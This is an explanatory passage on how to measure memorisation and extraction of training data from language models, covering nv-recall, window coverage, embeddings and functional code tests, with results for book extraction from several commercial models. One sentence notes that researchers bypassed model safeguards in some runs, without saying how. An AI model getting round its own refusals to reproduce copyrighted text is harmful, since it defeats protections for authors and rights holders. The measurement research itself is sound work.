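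The computation is also large, because the table grows with the product of the two lengths. The table has about 6.5 billion cells for *Harry Potter* and Claude's version of it, and Ukkonen's band avoids computing few of them when the distance is large. A computer can still fill in the table, so interpreting the result is the bigger problem.

### Adding up matching blocks

Adding up the lengths of the passages that the two texts share is more informative. Cooper and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of books in open models. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, 50 tokens at a time. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

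Matching blocks of words gave a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Matching whole sentences gave 0.934, because a single changed comma stops a sentence from matching. A third score, based on how often each word occurs, was 0.9999, but it ignores word order, so a copy with all its words shuffled would score the same. Most of the differences were in formatting and British or American spelling. One of Hagrid's lines that had looked invented matches editions printed before 2004.

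Simple block matching works for a copy this good. In a looser output it also counts short runs of words that match by chance. The researchers who tested Claude and GPT-4.1 therefore used a stricter measure, near-verbatim recall (nv-recall), which they published in January 2026. It works like this:

1. Convert both texts to lower case, standardise quotation marks, dashes and ellipses, and split the texts into words at the spaces.
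2. Find the longest run of words that occurs in both texts. Then search the text before it and the text after it in the same way, until nothing matches. The resulting blocks are in the same order in both texts.
3. Merge neighbouring blocks if the gap between them is at most 2 words in each text and the two gaps differ by at most 1 word.
4. Discard blocks of fewer than 20 words.
5. Merge again, this time allowing gaps of up to 10 words that differ by at most 3.
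6. Discard blocks of fewer than 100 words.
7. Add up the matching words in the remaining blocks, leaving out the gaps, and divide by the number of words in the book.

Punctuation stays attached to words, so "pencil" and "pencil," don't match, and a missing comma splits a block in two. The first merge repairs small breaks like this before the program discards short blocks. The first filter then removes chance matches that the second, looser merge might otherwise join.

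The final minimum of 100 words is about 130 to 140 tokens, nearly three times the length of the usual target suffix. The researchers found that lower minimums would also have been reasonable, but they preferred missing some copying to counting text that wasn't copied. They also tried merging blocks only if the words in the gap were within a small edit distance of the original. This requirement made no real difference, so they left it out.

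### An example with two blocks

Suppose a book has 200 words. A model reproduces the first 90 exactly, writes 4 words where the book has 6, reproduces the next 60 exactly, and stops.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find blocks | 90 words and 60 words |
| First merge | none, because the gap is 6 words in the book |
| First filter | both blocks stay |
| Second merge | one block of 150 matching words, because the gaps of 6 and 4 are within the limits |
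| Second filter | the block stays |
| nv-recall | 150 of 200 words, or 75% |

If the 4 new words don't occur in the book, the edit distance is 50, made up of 6 edits for the gap and 44 for the missing ending. The next table compares this output with two variations that contain the same 150 copied words.

| Output | Edit distance | nv-recall |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 75% |
| Continues with 300 unrelated words | 306 | 75% |
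| Has 9 new words in place of 11, then copies 60 words and stops | 50 | 0% |

The detour raises the edit distance from 50 to 306 but doesn't affect nv-recall. In the last row, the gap is one word too long for the second merge. Neither block reaches 100 words alone, so both are discarded, even though a 90-word exact copy would easily pass the standard test.

If a model copied 15 words, changed the next 3, and repeated this pattern to the end of a book, five sixths of the book would be intact, but nv-recall would be zero. A low value therefore doesn't rule out extensive copying. It can also mean that the copied text is in the wrong order, since the matching blocks must follow the order of the book.

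### Results for four commercial models

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They used thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, and chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. They gave each model the opening of a book and no other text from it, checked whether the model could complete the passage, and if so had it continue. They bypassed safeguards in some runs.

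These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | nv-recall | Longest block (words) | Generated words not counted as copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 2,421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 14,961 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 15,208 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 1,133 |

(The detailed results in the same paper give slightly lower values of 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%. They divide by a book length of 82,382 words, which may be too high. Cooper and colleagues note that their copy of the book, from the same collection, also includes the first chapter of the sequel.)

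Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other combinations of model and book had much lower percentages, such as 0.1% for Claude and *Catch-22*. Even a low percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. For example, the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700 words.

A high nv-recall doesn't guarantee a clean copy either. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* has an nv-recall of 97.5%, but it repeats long passages. The last column of the table therefore counts the words outside the matched blocks separately.

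The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the models. They used different settings for each one, mostly reported the run that extracted the most text, and didn't bypass safeguards in every case. Changing two settings had a large effect on Gemini's result. GPT-4.1's 4.0% mainly reflects its refusal to continue after the first chapter, and further runs extracted more. Each model had memorised at least as much of the book as its figure shows.

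As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. No model completed the opening well enough to reach the second stage, so the control doesn't directly test nv-recall. Still, a 100-word match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Covering a book with overlapping windows

A model may have memorised much more of a book than it produces in one long output, because the output can diverge from the book early on. Cooper and colleagues' main method in the 2025 study avoids this problem by testing every part of the book separately. They took a 100-token window starting every 10 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They then split each window in half, as in the standard test, and calculated the probability of the exact suffix.

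Coverage is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability reaches a chosen threshold τ. With steps of 10 characters, each character lies in roughly 20 suffixes. This overlap is deliberate, because a model may fail to reproduce the text from one starting point but succeed from another a few words later.

For Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*, the coverage depends heavily on the threshold:

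| Lowest probability that counts | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.3% |
| 1% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 43.3% |

This is the same model and book that gave a similarity of 0.992 for the whole generated text. The two results are compatible because the tests use different conditions. In the coverage test, the model is given only 50 tokens of context and must be likely to produce the exact suffix when its output is sampled. To generate the whole book, the researchers gave it up to 3,000 tokens of its own output as context and used beam search instead of sampling.

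Prefix length matters for other books too. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage at the 0.1% threshold rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without both the threshold and the prefix length.

The method is most useful for comparing books. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books in its training data, but it had memorised almost all of *1984*. Most of the 200 books that Cooper and colleagues tested had less than 2% coverage. Models of similar size also differed in their coverage of *The Alchemist*, which was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

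False positives were rare. In a novel published in 2025, no suffix apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of one in a thousand trillion. However, a model may have learned a covered passage from a source other than the book. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They included verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably seen elsewhere.

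This version of coverage requires exact suffixes, so it misses near-copies. The later work on *The Da Vinci Code* replaced the exact probability with the near-verbatim one, which captures near-copies at practical probabilities. But every window still starts from the book's real text, so coverage measures how much of a book a model can reproduce in pieces, not whether anyone could get the whole book without already having a copy.

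### The similarity of a typical passage

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) also moved through books in steps, but summarised the results differently. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 500 tokens at a time from nine books and compared the model's next 30 tokens with the original. Their main score was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. They reported the median for each book.

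*Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* had a median of 1, so in at least half of its passages the output contained exactly the same set of tokens as the original. Five of the nine books scored above 0.4 and the other four below 0.2. Two of those four were added to Project Gutenberg after the model's training cutoff, so scores below 0.2 are probably normal for text the model hasn't memorised.

A median can miss a lot of copying. If a model reproduced 45% of a book perfectly and failed on the rest, the median score would come from a failed passage. Jaccard similarity also ignores order and repetition, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" score 1. This matters more for whole books than for 30 tokens that follow a long prompt, because two unrelated novels share much of their vocabulary.

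Ma and colleagues also generated whole books from their first 500 tokens and compared each complete output with the original. They obtained a close copy of *Alice* from the older Llama 3 70B. The chat version of Llama 3.1 was worse at reproducing known books than the versions that only continue text, but it scored higher on the two late additions to Project Gutenberg. Ma and colleagues suggest that chat training may have brought out newer memorised text. It seems at least as likely that whole-text similarity partly reflects how a model writes.

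### Why five matching words are too few

The minimum match length can change a book's score more than anything else. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports the share of a book's words covered by matches of five or more consecutive words. Its researchers fine-tuned commercial models on some books, prompted them with plot summaries of excerpts from others, and combined the matches from 100 outputs per excerpt. Coverage reached 85 to 90% for some books.

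Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measure is invalid. Many five-word phrases are ordinary English. The researchers also generated 100 outputs per excerpt, so they compared the book with about a hundred times its length in generated text. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six places count as covered. A plot summary also contains names, events and sometimes exact wording, which a model can use to rebuild short stretches of the original. The researchers removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but this doesn't catch phrases that the model assembles from words scattered across the prompt.

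In 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output shared more than 20 consecutive words with its excerpt. When GPT-4o was trained on artificial stories instead of real books, coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was still 19.4%. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* describes the results of this experiment as near-zero extraction, but the same percentage in the main results would count as a fifth of the book.

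Cooper helped to develop two rival measures, nv-recall and window coverage, but the criticism is still convincing. Nobody ran the five-word test on books published after the models' training, and without that comparison there is no way to tell how much of the 85 to 90% is memorised. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of up to about 460 words in a single output, are real extraction.

### None of these figures is a legal test

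In the United States, copyright infringement depends on whether two works are substantially similar. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that appeals courts assess this differently. The 100-word minimum in nv-recall and the 0.1% threshold in window coverage protect against false positives. They have no special legal meaning, and an nv-recall of zero does not show that nothing was copied.

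A high figure doesn't establish infringement either, because the copying may be fair use, which US law permits without the owner's consent. Courts also consider whether a copy could replace the original in the market, which these measures don't assess. Generating *Harry Potter* with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost about $120, far more than buying the book. Cooper and colleagues argue that the case for holding a developer responsible is stronger if simple prompts produce a copy, and weaker if a user has to make hundreds or thousands of attempts.

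Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training images. US courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy in a model only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits.) If they are right, a high nv-recall from a short opening would be stronger evidence of a copy than high window coverage, because the windows require at least half of the book as prompts.

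## Copying that edit distance does not detect

A model can reproduce a text closely enough for any reader to recognise it, yet its output can be as many edits from the original as an unrelated text would be. This happens when the model paraphrases, reorders or translates the text, or rewrites a program's code without changing what the program does.

### Copies with a large edit distance

The harbour passage has two sentences of 25 tokens each. If a model outputs them in the opposite order, it has copied every word, but the edit distance is more than 40 out of 50. Edit distance has no operation for moving text, so it treats a moved sentence as a different one. BLEU gives the same output a score of 0.97, which makes it a better test for reordered text. Block matching is also a better test if it ignores order, which nv-recall does not.

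A paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes most of the words. "A single clerk could open the other ledger, which recorded vessels that had failed to arrive" reveals most of the first harbour sentence but shares hardly any phrases with it. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) also mentions idea memorisation, where an output reveals information from the training text without repeating its wording, for example by condensing the text. Translation is an even clearer case, since a French version of the harbour story would share almost no tokens with the English one.

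Models can learn facts from a paraphrase and reveal them later. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on reworded biographies, and both could still reveal personal details. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model produced these details more accurately than models trained on the original biographies. But after training on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the models did no better than chance on the original questions.

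In code, a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does:

```
def total_cost(prices, rate):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price * rate
    return total

def total_cost(items, factor):
    result = 0
    for item in items:
        result += item * factor
    return result
```

The first function has 23 tokens, not counting spaces and line breaks. Its four variables occur nine times, so renaming them gives an edit distance of 9, or 39% of the tokens, although both functions return the same result for every input. A tester can reduce the distance to zero by numbering the variables in order of appearance before comparing the texts, but that doesn't help if the model also restructures the code.

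### Comparing meaning with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network produces it, and developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They might train it on pairs, such as questions and their answers, until each text's embedding is closer to its partner's than to those of other texts.

To compare two texts, a program multiplies their lists number by number and adds up the results. Developers usually scale each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. The score is then called cosine similarity, and identical lists score 1. With lists of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) score 0.6. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

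Rewording a text or moving its sentences usually changes the embedding very little, and an embedding model trained on several languages can match a text with its translation. Searching is also fast, because a program embeds each text once and then multiplies the embeddings for each pair, whereas edit distance needs a whole table per pair. The main disadvantage is that the score is hard to check, because a cosine similarity of 0.95 doesn't correspond to anything specific in the text, the way an edit distance of 5 corresponds to five edits.

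### Exercises that OLMo 2 reproduced

Barbero and colleagues used embeddings to look for copies of fine-tuning data, the sample questions and answers that train a text-continuing model to act as an assistant. They chose OLMo 2 13B because its developers have published all 939,344 examples. They had the model write its own examples and searched the published data for the closest match to each.

One output was a multiple-choice exercise:

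| | Model output | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Find the value of y from (12)^3 x 6^4 ÷ 432 = y? | the same |
| Options | 2456, 4578, 6234, 7386, 5184 | 2356, 3467, 4567, 5189, 5184 |
| Correct answer | E | E |
| Heading of the solution | Explanation | Random thoughts |

The working is also almost the same. The two texts have a Levenshtein similarity of 0.699, far below the usual threshold of 0.9, but an embedding similarity of 0.986. Most people would call this a copy with new wrong answers.

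Barbero and colleagues found that hardly any of 100,000 outputs reached 0.9 by Levenshtein or Indel similarity. They then generated a million outputs, compared them with the training data using Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-001, and counted every output above 0.95 as memorised, and far more passed. They conclude that string matching undercounts extractable data by a factor of at least ten, and call this a conservative estimate. However, they show both sets of scores only as histograms and state neither rate. In a summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, they say more broadly that models leak "at least ten times more training data than previously believed".

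They also found that longer outputs consistently had lower Levenshtein similarity. Part of the reason may be that two texts of different lengths can't have a similarity higher than the shorter length divided by the longer. In another example, the model reproduced a question about interest on a bank loan, followed by the answer. The closest training example also has five answer options and a worked solution, so it is about twice as long. Even a perfect copy of the question could not have scored much above 0.5, and this one scored 0.43. The two questions differ by only four words out of 36, so comparing them alone would give a similarity of 0.89.

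Another possible reason is that the model copies long texts less accurately. The researchers did not separate these effects. The standard test avoids the problem by always comparing 50 tokens.

Some of the undercount therefore comes from comparing whole examples. If a tester compared only the questions, the first exercise would match with no edits, and the loan question would fall just outside a 10% limit. However, short questions can match by coincidence. The question about *y* is shorter than the 50 tokens that Cooper gives as the usual minimum for evidence of extraction. Its unusual numbers make a coincidence less likely, but a question with rounder numbers could easily appear twice.

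### Similar meaning without copying

Barbero and colleagues deliberately count patterns and templates as memorised data, as well as specific texts. This makes sense for their purpose, since a company that wants a competitor's training data may not care about the exact wording. But a model can also learn how a certain kind of exercise looks and then write new ones. The outputs they publish include both:

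| Embedding similarity | Model output | Closest training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Price of saris after two discounts, with a wrong answer | The same question, with the right answer |
| 0.95 | A list of equations to solve | A list with the same phrases but different equations |
| 0.94 | How many people shared a pizza with 16 slices | How many friends shared one with 24 slices |
| 0.90 | Cost of renting a car for a week, with a mileage fee | Cost of a six-day rental, with insurance and a repair |
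| 0.75 | Which musical "September Song" comes from | Who wrote "Send In the Clowns" |

The researchers chose the limit of 0.95 by reading samples like these, and only the first two rows count as memorised. The equations in the second row are all different, but the wording around them is the same, down to "Solve this plz". A model is unlikely to write that without having trained on similar lists, but it could have learned the phrases from hundreds of them. In the first row, the model's calculation ends in 324 instead of 342. This mistake would matter to anyone who wanted to reuse the exercise, but it barely affects the score.

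The last row also shows that unrelated texts can score far above zero. How far depends on the embedding model. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used a different embedding model to search the training data of OLMo 3 for versions of test questions. For one set of reasoning problems, even the closest texts scored only about 0.4. A tester therefore can't use 0.95 as a universal limit and has to choose a new one for each embedding model and kind of text.

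Their study supports the view that string matching misses a great deal. They collected pairs of a test question and a training text that required the same solution, and tested the filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data. No single filter caught more than 6.5% of the pairs. High embedding scores were also unreliable. Among the candidate pairs that scored above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were equivalent. For Codeforces programming problems, the closest text was equivalent only 28.4% of the time, although 75.9% of the problems had an equivalent among the closest 100 texts in each dataset.

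Equivalent texts need not be copies of each other, either. One of their pairs consists of two functions that flatten a nested list, one with a loop and the other with recursion. Two programmers could easily have written these independently, and a model that has learned to program could have written one without copying the other. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* draws the same distinction, noting that a high cosine similarity doesn't show whether training on a text caused the resemblance.

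To tell whether close matches are evidence of copying, a tester needs a matched control, which is text of the same kind that the model did not train on. Cooper and colleagues expect a valid extraction test to find nothing in such text. For OLMo 2, a tester could collect new exercises from the same sources, remove any duplicates of the training data, and find the closest training example to each. If 5% of these exercises scored above 0.95, a model that had only learned to write similar exercises might also reach 5%. With 939,344 training examples, some close matches are likely even without copying.

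Barbero and colleagues didn't run a control like this. They remark that the outputs are much closer to the training data than one might expect, but they don't measure how much similarity to expect. Their only baseline is the same model with a generic prompt, which gave an average similarity to the closest training example of 0.857, compared with 0.892 for their main prompt.

Their evidence is stronger for Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which its developers trained on maths problems by reinforcement learning. The model reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The researchers also found that the probability of some training questions had risen from 10⁻¹¹ before this training to 10⁻⁵ after it. They didn't check whether new questions in the same style had become more probable too.

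They also trained a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 outputs instead of the original data. It did about as well as the model trained on the original data on most of eight benchmarks, but its score for following instructions was 0.50 rather than 0.66. The outputs are therefore useful for training, though newly written exercises could be just as useful as copied ones.

The factor of ten is not a reliable estimate of the amount of memorised text that string matching misses. The comparison has no control, it uses two unrelated limits (0.9 on one scale and 0.95 on another), and it divides by a rate close to zero. The individual examples are convincing evidence that a 10% edit limit misses some copied exercises, but nobody has measured how many.

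### Code that does the same thing

Programs allow a stricter test of meaning, because a tester can run them. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to two versions of OLMo 3 32B. The earlier version had finished its main training, and the later one had also gone through mid-training, an additional stage on selected data. If only the later version reproduces a function from that data, the added training is the likely cause.

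From CraneCode, a dataset of rewritten Python code, they picked 5,000 functions that another model had judged to contain proprietary logic, such as pricing rules. They prompted both versions with the first line of each function and up to 250 tokens of the code before it.

The first test looked for near-verbatim copies, defined as those with a BLEU score of at least 0.75. The later version reproduced 1.6% of the functions and the earlier one 1.2%, but the later version alone reproduced only 0.5%. Without comparing the two versions, a tester might have attributed all 1.6% to the added training, more than three times that 0.5%. The earlier version may have reproduced functions because it had seen similar code, or because they are predictable from the code around them.

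(The two rates differ by 0.4 percentage points and not 0.5 because the earlier version also reproduced a few functions that the later one missed.)

Next, they had an AI coding agent write ten test inputs for each function, run the original and the models' versions, and compare everything the functions did, including error messages and changes to files. A function passed if at least 80% of the results matched. This took two to five minutes per function and gave a usable result for about 90% of them.

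In CraneCode, 1.0% of the functions passed this test only for the later version and also had a BLEU score below 0.75. In C and Rust code from another dataset, the figure was 3.4%. Of all the functions that passed the functional test, 92.2% were below the BLEU limit. Conversely, 66.9% of the near-verbatim copies failed the functional test. Edit distance was not the criterion in these comparisons, but the published examples include it:

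| Function | Edit similarity | Embedding similarity | Same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales commission, later version | 0.54 | 0.98 | 80% |
| Password search, later version | 0.52 | 0.97 | 100% |
| Password search, earlier version | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0% |
| Book ratings, later version | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0% |

The commission function contains rates for the Bulgarian cities of Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. The later version reproduced the rates in differently structured code, while the earlier one invented rates for New York and other American cities. For the password search, the version that doesn't work has the higher edit similarity. The model copied the book ratings function almost exactly, but replaced a secret access key with a variable name. A 10% edit limit would count this copy as memorised even though it doesn't leak the key.

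The functional rates probably overstate the effect of the added training. In C, the later version passed the test for 8.1% of the functions and the earlier one for 6.3%, a net gain of 1.8 percentage points. Since 3.4% passed only in the later version, at least 1.6% must have passed only in the earlier one. Outputs evidently change for other reasons besides memorisation, which may account for some of the gains too. Meeus and colleagues also acknowledge that the added training may simply have made the model better at programming.

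A match also does not show that the model leaked one particular owner's code. Functions that passed the functional test without being near-verbatim copies had an average of 83 counterparts with similar meaning in the training data, so the model may have learned their logic from many versions. Functions that passed neither test had an average of 14. Some of the functions, such as one that allows drivers to go 5 miles an hour faster on their birthday, also look more like programming exercises than trade secrets.

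Running every function takes a lot of resources, so Meeus and colleagues checked whether less demanding measures could replace the functional test. They used 4,510 CraneCode functions, 89 of which the later version had reproduced with the same behaviour, and set each measure to wrongly flag 1% of the others. Edit similarity found 26% of the 89 and four embedding models found between 27% and 30%, so embeddings were hardly better than edit distance for code. Asking a language model whether two functions do the same thing worked best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 68%. It flagged about 61 functions correctly and 44 wrongly, so a tester would still need to run the functions it flags.

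### Which measure to use

The choice of measure depends on what the tester wants to know. Any result is much easier to interpret if the tester also applies the measure to similar text that the model has not seen.

| Question | Measure | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model leak a phone number or an access key? | Exact match | Compare only the number or key and ignore the words around it. |
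| Did it copy a passage? | Edit distance | Allow up to 10% for comparison with published rates. Add BLEU if sentences may be in a different order. |
| Did it copy a book? | Block matching | Count only long blocks, and report the rest of the output separately. |
| Did it reuse an exercise? | Edit distance, then embeddings | Compare the questions without the answer options. Use embeddings to find reworded candidates, and read them. |
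| Did it copy a program? | Edit distance and functional tests | Number the variables before comparing the text. Then run both programs on the same inputs, and test a model that has not trained on the code. |
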